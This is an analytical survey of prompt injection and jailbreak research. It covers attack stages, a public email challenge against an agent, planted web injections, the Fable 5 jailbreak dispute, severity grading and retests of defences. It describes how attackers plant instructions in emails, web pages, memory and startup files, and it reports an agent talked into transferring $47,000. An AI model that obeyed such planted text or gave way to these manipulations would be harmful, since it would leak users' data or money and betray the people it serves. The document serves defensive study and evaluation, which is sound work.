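Dividing an attack this way shows where a defender could interrupt it. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the attacker could keep sending new orders only because the first ones were saved in the model's memory. Requiring the user's approval before anything was saved there could have prevented this remote control, though the web page would still have influenced one conversation.

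Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None went through more than five stages. They report in their abstract that at least 21 went through four or more stages, and in their introduction that at least 15 did. Their list contains 22. The figure of 15 appears to cover only 2025 and January 2026.

They also write that attacks have steadily grown longer. In their data, most of the growth came early: the average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024, then only to 4.0 in the final period. The 2023 average is based on three cases. The trend may also partly reflect which attacks researchers chose to demonstrate, since a longer attack makes a more interesting paper.

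The definition of persistence is also broad. It includes a malicious email or document that stays where the attacker put it until an assistant retrieves it, which is how EchoLeak reaches four stages. Excluding this kind of persistence would reduce the number of cases that reach four stages from 22 to 17 of the 36. Counting an email as persistent makes some sense because it can work more than once, but removing it is much easier than finding a false memory among months of notes.

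### The assistant that kept its secret

Irarrázaval's public challenge had a more reassuring result. About 6,000 emailed attempts, from about 2,000 attackers according to Willison, failed to get a secret out of an OpenClaw agent. The agent had only about 15 lines of security instructions.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000 emails sent to the agent, which came from 1,600 senders within three days. Most were single attempts rather than conversations. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Emails that posed as support requests or claimed to come from authorities came closer to succeeding than plain commands to ignore instructions.

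After a few hundred attacks, the agent also began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. Later attackers therefore faced a more cautious agent, so the attempts weren't independent. An upper limit of about 0.05% on the attack success rate, based on 6,000 failures, may be too low for an agent facing its first attack.

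The task was also easier than an assistant's normal work. The agent never had a good reason to reveal the secret, so a rule against ever revealing it was enough. A working assistant has to send some private information to some people, and an attacker can try to become one of the approved recipients.

The challenge counted only leaks as successes, but the emails did other damage. Google suspended the agent's account, which took three days to restore, and the bill for running the model reached $500. Under NIST's classification, causing such damage deliberately would be an attack on the system's availability. Someone could also flood an assistant with obvious injections so that it starts to skip genuine messages.

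Zhang and colleagues reported an 87.5% success rate against the same agent software, OpenClaw. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model, the goal and the attacker's skill were all different. But although nobody extracted Irarrázaval's secret, that doesn't show that OpenClaw's memory is equally safe.

In November 2024, players of a public online game paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions not to release the money. One player persuaded it to transfer about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware. The case shows that an agent can be persuaded to hand over real money, but because the money was the game's prize, it doesn't show that anyone has stolen money this way.

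### Instructions planted on the web

Many people who plant instructions for AI systems are not criminals. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known injection phrases. They reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to more than 15,300.

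Website operators had written about 81% of the injections in the archive. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. Many contained instructions for the model to produce random numbers or an unrelated story. A publisher may see this as a defence against a company that copies its articles without permission, but a person whose assistant returns nonsense as a result would see it as sabotage.

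Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections on 13 models that had to summarise web pages. In 5,200 trials, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of these injections would therefore probably fail.

Nearly all of the injections found were blunt commands to abandon the current task, because the researchers searched for those phrases. The count would not include an injection that used a false refund rule, as in the marketplace benchmark. It is therefore a minimum for the pages searched, and more careful attacks may succeed more often than the study's success rates suggest.

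Some companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 examples, from 31 companies in 14 industries, of what Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. This is stronger evidence of actual use than a laboratory test, but the figures cover only attempts, not how many assistants saved the recommendations or how many customers acted on them.

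### Check Point's figures for March to May 2026

Check Point's software inspects its customers' prompts for malicious content. The company reported that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what it observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long inputs are more typical of web pages and documents that an agent reads, so Check Point considers the pattern consistent with a rise in indirect prompt injection.

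The explanation is plausible, but the data would also fit others. Check Point notes that companies were adopting more agents and that prompts were growing to include large blocks of outside material. Longer texts give a detector more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags one passage in 1,000. A prompt with one passage then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a prompt with ten has a chance of

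1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

In this example, the detection rate rises tenfold with no attacks. The calculation doesn't show that this happened to Check Point, but ruling it out would require the detector's false-alarm rate for texts of different lengths and a hand-checked sample of detections.

Check Point's advertising leaves out the uncertainty. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* has the heading "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", but the text below it mentions only longer malicious inputs. SmarterArticles then repeats the fivefold rise as a measurement of indirect prompt injection, without saying that it was inferred from the length of the inputs.

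Check Point's figure of nearly 1% and the web study's figure of eight pages per million are compatible. Check Point counts prompts from organisations that bought its protection, while Khodayari and colleagues counted pages in an archive. One malicious page can enter thousands of prompts, and malicious emails never appear in a web archive.

### Criminal and state attacks

The most serious crime that Check Point Research (2026) reported in May was by an operator who used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and run more than 5,000 automated commands. The operator had first jailbroken a coding agent by putting instructions in a file that the agent read at the start of every session. The agencies harmed weren't using the AI system, so the case is evidence about misuse, not about assistants turning against their users.

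There is less evidence of criminals attacking other people's AI systems. Check Point's May bulletin mentions phishing campaigns that used indirect prompt injection. Its later report cites ten verified cases in which someone planted injections aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys, though these aims alone don't show that the attacks caused any losses.

Self-spreading malware has also reached coding agents. One program installed itself in Claude Code and similar tools as it moved between computers. Another, called GlassWorm, copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 code repositories. Both were conventional malware that used AI tools to hide or spread, and they didn't need to manipulate a model to run.

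*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents. Check Point had already found jailbreak kits for coding agents on sale in criminal forums. A market for such tools could let less skilled people carry out attacks, though the fact that a tool is for sale doesn't prove that it works or that anyone has used it.

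The clearest example involving a state's interests is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which relied on volume. According to Check Point, it published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. The audit tested for those narratives, so that rate doesn't describe ordinary conversations. Some of the articles may also have reached the chatbots through training data instead of live web searches, so this may be only partly an attack on deployed models.

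These cases cover only some of Brodt and colleagues' seven stages. People outside research have placed malicious text where models will read it, written commands to override a model's restrictions, and tried to make instructions persist in assistants' memories. The Freysa player reached the final stage by obtaining money, though in a game. Brodt and colleagues found only two attacks that gave someone continuing remote control through prompts alone, and both were demonstrations. Their examples of reconnaissance and of prompts that copy themselves also come from research. GlassWorm spread outside research, but as ordinary software rather than as a prompt.

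Confirmed losses are much rarer than disclosed flaws. Among Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases, only Freysa involved a transfer of real money. Those cases end in January 2026, before most of Check Point's.

### Attacks that nobody reports

A low number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows how a theft could leave no trace for the victim to find. Researchers showed that when the agent was connected to a Gmail account, an email could make it collect private data from the inbox and send it out. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

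*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the data left from the company's servers instead of the user's computer. The user's browser and the employer's security software might therefore have recorded nothing. A victim who later found the data for sale would have little reason to suspect an email that the agent had read weeks earlier.

Commercial interests push some vendors to overstate these attacks and others to understate them. Check Point, Invariant and Manifold gain customers when people fear the attacks, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gain when people trust their assistants. These interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Check Point's count of its detections. The Hacker News, by contrast, could confirm Manifold's finding by examining the extension.

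"No known exploitation" is also stronger evidence for some products than for others. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so once it understood EchoLeak it could look for signs of similar attacks on customers, though it had a reason to hope it would find none. For Claude for Chrome, Hexnode (2026) could say only that no exploitation had been publicly reported by 16 July, which would also be true if a malicious extension had read people's mail without their noticing.

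## Jailbreak reports and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Unlike victims of indirect injection, who may never learn of the attack, people who jailbreak a model often announce it, but it is hard to establish what the announcement proves. In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest models three days after their release, and Anthropic shut off public access to them for almost three weeks.

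### What a jailbreak report has to establish

A jailbreak report has to show that the named model produced the output. A screenshot is poor evidence of this, because the answer may have come from an older model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request.

The developer must also have meant the model to refuse. This can be hard to determine in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They should allow benign work, such as debugging. They allow many low-risk requests but deliberately block a large share as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Someone who gets an answer to a request blocked under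 that margin has bypassed a safeguard but may not have obtained anything dangerous.

A report should also compare the output with what an attacker could get elsewhere. If a web search or a weaker model gives equally useful information, the jailbreak has added little to what the attacker can do.

Finally, it matters how widely the method works and how many attempts it took. Developers call a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all of the dangerous tasks in a field, and narrow if it unblocks only one or a few.

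### What testers had found before the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The 1 July date in Moonshot's reply about Kimi K3 is when Fable 5 became available again. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said at launch that an external bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak.

Most of those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8, which the public bounty used behind similar safeguards, according to the Fable 5 system card. By 5 June the bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, and two had succeeded, each on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions. None succeeded, but 2,000 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.15%. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation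 after a block, as a real attacker might.

Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. The new safeguards therefore made a large difference, at least against that attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole task. The institute warned that these times did not measure how strong the safeguards were, because its testing was too short and its methods were too new to this setting. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it knew that jailbreaks existed and claimed only that nobody had found a universal one.

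### The public claim

Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including hacking and explosives, along with the model's alleged system prompt.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The spokesperson didn't say which model had produced the outputs that weren't from Fable 5, but Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is an obvious candidate. Outsiders can't check this, but Anthropic can, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

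The two sides also defined "jailbreak" differently. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Getting the model to continue after it had refused in conversation didn't count, because the classifiers work separately from the model. Under the usual, broader definition, overcoming a refusal is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. Pliny may therefore have jailbroken the model in this sense without getting anything dangerous from it. The system prompt doesn't help settle the dispute, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

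### The Amazon finding and the export controls

The report that led to government action came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It objected that applying the same standard to every company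 would stop nearly all new releases. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The government's reasons are harder to establish. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had heard of jailbreaks by Amazon "and several other companies", and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The administration attributed the jailbreak report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

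Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model for jailbreaks but acknowledged that it regularly consults the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use them to understand and repair vulnerabilities, but attackers can also build on them.

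The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after government approval on 26 June.

### How strong was the finding?

Nobody disputes that Fable 5 produced the output, but it is less clear whether it should have refused. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it privately. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the report showed only the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day, and so did not show a bypass. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws themselves. Moussouris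 has long experience in this field and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, but Anthropic chose who would see the report.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic officials at first told the government that the finding did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic was describing a "reported bypass" that reached into the safety margin. The later description seems better, because the model had given an answer that its safeguards should have blocked, even if the answer was probably harmless.

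To find out whether other models could produce the same output, Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it reported no trials on harder targets, so its finding is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done there. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials in a test on the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A technique tested only on easy flaws would look harmless even if it could unlock those stronger abilities.

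Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which looks wrong for this technique. Moussouris had also predicted that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. That was at least partly right, because the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

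Anthropic had changed its rules by September. It lets any customer use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and its policy permits the model to write inputs that demonstrate them. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained might therefore no longer count as a jailbreak.

### Proposals for grading severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS proposed one on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic outlined an overlapping proposal, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic had published a fuller draft by 4 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) appeared.

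| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does the method work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Who can get hold of the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate score | Depth |

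Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon finding would also start at CJS-0, even if other people could easily repeat it.

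The choice of test cases therefore matters a lot, because a broad method can score zero if the person reporting it tried only easy tasks and no reviewer notices and raises the level. A developer also has an interest in a low score for its own model. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it and test it on other companies' models. That would be more independent, and might have settled in June whether the Amazon method worked on harder code.

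Anthropic used the new vocabulary in September, when it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is a universal one that is easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. The statement therefore does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak (CJS-3), such as a powerful method that only specialists could find.

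Outside testers found Fable 5.1 hard to break. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers got an exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help but, unlike in June, did not report testing this.

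### One message or many

The depth score in CNAS's proposal separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that work over a longer conversation or an agent's task. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study from 27 May, suggests that this difference can change which model looks safest. It tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

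| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were practically tied on single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok without reasoning was the least. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved the success rate of attacks in conversations, so a score may not apply to the same model with different settings.

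The length of the exchange may not explain all of these differences. Extra turns alone shouldn't make a model safer, because an attacker can still open with the best single prompt. Yet all three Nova models had much lower rates in conversations, so the two tests probably differed in what the attackers asked for or in how Cisco counted attempts. Small gaps between models in the conversation results also mean little, because each model's roughly 466 attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation aren't independent. This can't explain the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok, which is far too large.

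Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers conclude that models' own defences are inadequate. Conley and Chang acknowledge the limits of their figures. They deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, so the rates don't show how often jailbreaks work in ordinary use. A successful jailbreak also wasn't necessarily serious, because the single-prompt test counted profanity as well as more dangerous content. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, whereas Fable 5 relies on such filters for its strongest protection against misuse.

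## Trials of defences

Filters like those that protect Fable 5 are one defence against attacks through an AI system's behaviour. Developers also train models to give some instructions priority over others, design agents so that a stranger's text can do little harm, and ask users to approve risky actions. Almost every published defence comes with a trial in which it worked, so judging a defence requires knowing how its trial was run.

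### How to test a defence

A trial should compare the attack success rate on the same tasks with and without the defence. It should use adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones, because people who design defences know the fixed attacks in public benchmarks, and their defences may block little beyond those particular texts.

The trial should also measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because a change that improves robustness can make a model less useful. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, to resist attempts to override its instructions, and included exercises that penalised needless refusals. When they left those exercises out, the model's average robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

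How much utility an agent loses from a defence depends on the tasks. With no defence, GPT-4o completed about half of its tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Most defended agents stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence built around GPT-4o caused a sharp drop. Attacks on AgentDyn rarely succeeded against most of these defences, largely because the defences blocked so much legitimate work.

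### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with software that revised its attempts based on earlier results. The table gives the success rates for 11 of the defences.

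| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
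| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attacks got past it every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence.

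The defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence at all, so they assumed a large computing budget and gave their software each filter's confidence score. The high rates therefore don't predict how often a criminal would succeed. They also used different tasks for different defences, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

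People did even better than the software. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. In a selected set of scenarios, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with many people, but a company with a popular product also faces many attackers.

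A trial of this kind can show that a defence is weak but never that it is strong. The best result for a defence is that testers, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later did poorly on other attacks and data.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2024 with three levels: the system prompt, then the user, then the results of tool calls. They tried it on GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). OpenAI has since added a level for application developers, between the system prompt and the user.

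Guo and colleagues define the rule precisely. Start with all possible answers and go through the levels from the top. Let *B* be the set of answers that the higher levels still allow, and *C* the set that the next level asks for. The new set is

*B* ∩ *C* if some answer belongs to both, and otherwise *B*.

Suppose the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French. The model should answer in French without the PIN. If a web page then contains an instruction to print the PIN, the model should ignore that instruction because it conflicts with the system prompt. Read literally, though, the rule also lets the model follow any instruction in a web page that doesn't conflict with the system prompt or the user's request. For example, an instruction to recommend a certain hotel may not conflict with a user's request for a good one.

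To train GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks whose results a short program could check. Another model wrote the conflicting lower-level message, trying several versions and keeping the one most likely to succeed. Because this model always attacked the current version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacks became harder to resist as training went on.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went, with a bonus for success.

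| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the success rate by about two thirds, even though the attackers tried harder against the trained model. This is stronger evidence than a score on fixed attacks, but the tasks were of the same types as those used in training. The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each answer. Its additional benefit is less certain, because attackers broke about 31 tasks without it and about 19 with it. If the tasks were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

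The results for agents were mixed. The trained model resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's own fixed set, up from 44%, but on an outside benchmark it improved only from 88% to 91%. The improvement also depended on which two levels conflicted. Resistance rose from 83% to 95% when a user contradicted a developer, but stayed at 86% when a developer contradicted the system prompt. Adding levels increases the number of pairs the model must handle correctly, from three pairs with three levels to ten with five.

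Training made the model slightly worse in ordinary chats. A judge preferred it to OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of them, down from 71% before training. Its scores on science questions didn't change.

When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. The monitor slowed this rise. OpenAI later used a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6, which greatly improved GPT-5.6's resistance to direct attacks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes the ranking of instructions as brittle in commercial models, though the evaluations it cites are from 2024 and 2025.

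### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker agent

When OpenAI trains its browser agent to resist attacks, it concentrates on those that currently succeed. A study from November 2026 suggests that the variety of successful attacks used in training matters more than their number.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. The researchers ran both tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, trained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested the copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

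| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, worst case | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is partly because automated attackers tend to reuse a trick that works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so an attacker can pass them by rephrasing the same trick.

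That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the main result is weak. The test used only 40 tasks. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, but if the two collections were equally good, RL-Hammer's would still come out ahead in at least three of four about 31% of the time. The comparison changed both the tool and the number of attacks, so it doesn't show that adding more attacks from the same tool does harm. Nor does it show that training made the model worse, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model.

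PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86%. That is only three more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which suggests that training did no visible harm but is weak evidence that it helped.

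Damianakis and Psounis argue that training on a few techniques leaves a model exposed to the rest. They compared four automated attackers and found that the one that succeeded in the most scenarios didn't always use the widest range of techniques. A developer who counts only successful attacks could therefore choose the wrong one for training.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

The simplest filter is a small classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It works with any model and doesn't require retraining the model, so it appeals to companies that rent one.

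PIGuard, the filter that did best in Nasr and colleagues' retest, has also faced a weaker adaptive attacker. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built software that revises an injection based only on whether it succeeded. The software isn't given the filter's scores or told which defence is in use, and it must produce one text that works on users with different requests. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. This is well below the 71% in the retest, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Much of a filter's protection may therefore depend on attackers learning little about it.

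A more elaborate defence tests whether outside text caused the agent's planned action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent after each tool result and has the model choose its next action again from a cleaned version of the result, without carrying anything out. If the agent planned to send an email but the model no longer chooses to when given the cleaned version, the instruction probably came from the tool result. The software then removes the suspicious instructions, keeps the useful information and lets the agent continue.

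AgentSentry had the best results of any filter-like defence described here. In tests on AgentDojo with three families of attack and three models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of their tasks while under attack. The best rival defence for each model let through between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks. The zero success rate doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which are examined separately in the paper.

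The defence also raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks, equivalent to two to five of AgentDojo's 97. Such rates matter more when attacks are rare. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack and 2% of the others set off an alarm, a company will see about 200 false alarms for every real attack. AgentSentry's false alarms should do less damage than most because the agent usually continues the task, whereas many filters stop it.

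Filters still have some use against careless attackers. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, call them a "useful—but limited" part of a defence.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, assumes that a model may act on whatever a stranger writes and limits the consequences. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

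A privileged model first writes a plan, which is a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the email. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.

A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out and the privileged model never receives it, so the sender can't add a step to the program.

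In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, one of them quarantined. DeepMind researchers later pointed out that an attacker could still fool the quarantined model into returning the wrong recipient. The assistant would then follow the right plan but send the message to the wrong person.

CaMeL tracks where data comes from. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value computed from the email inherits the email's tag, so Bob's address counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against a rule. The rule for sending email might accept only addresses the user already trusts. If Bob's address isn't one of them, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

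CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, like the permissions in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy. Hardy's capabilities gave a program access to a file, whereas CaMeL's describe a piece of data, and a rule decides how that data can be used. Neither defence depends on anyone recognising an attack.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The researchers had set no rules for tool calls, so this improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

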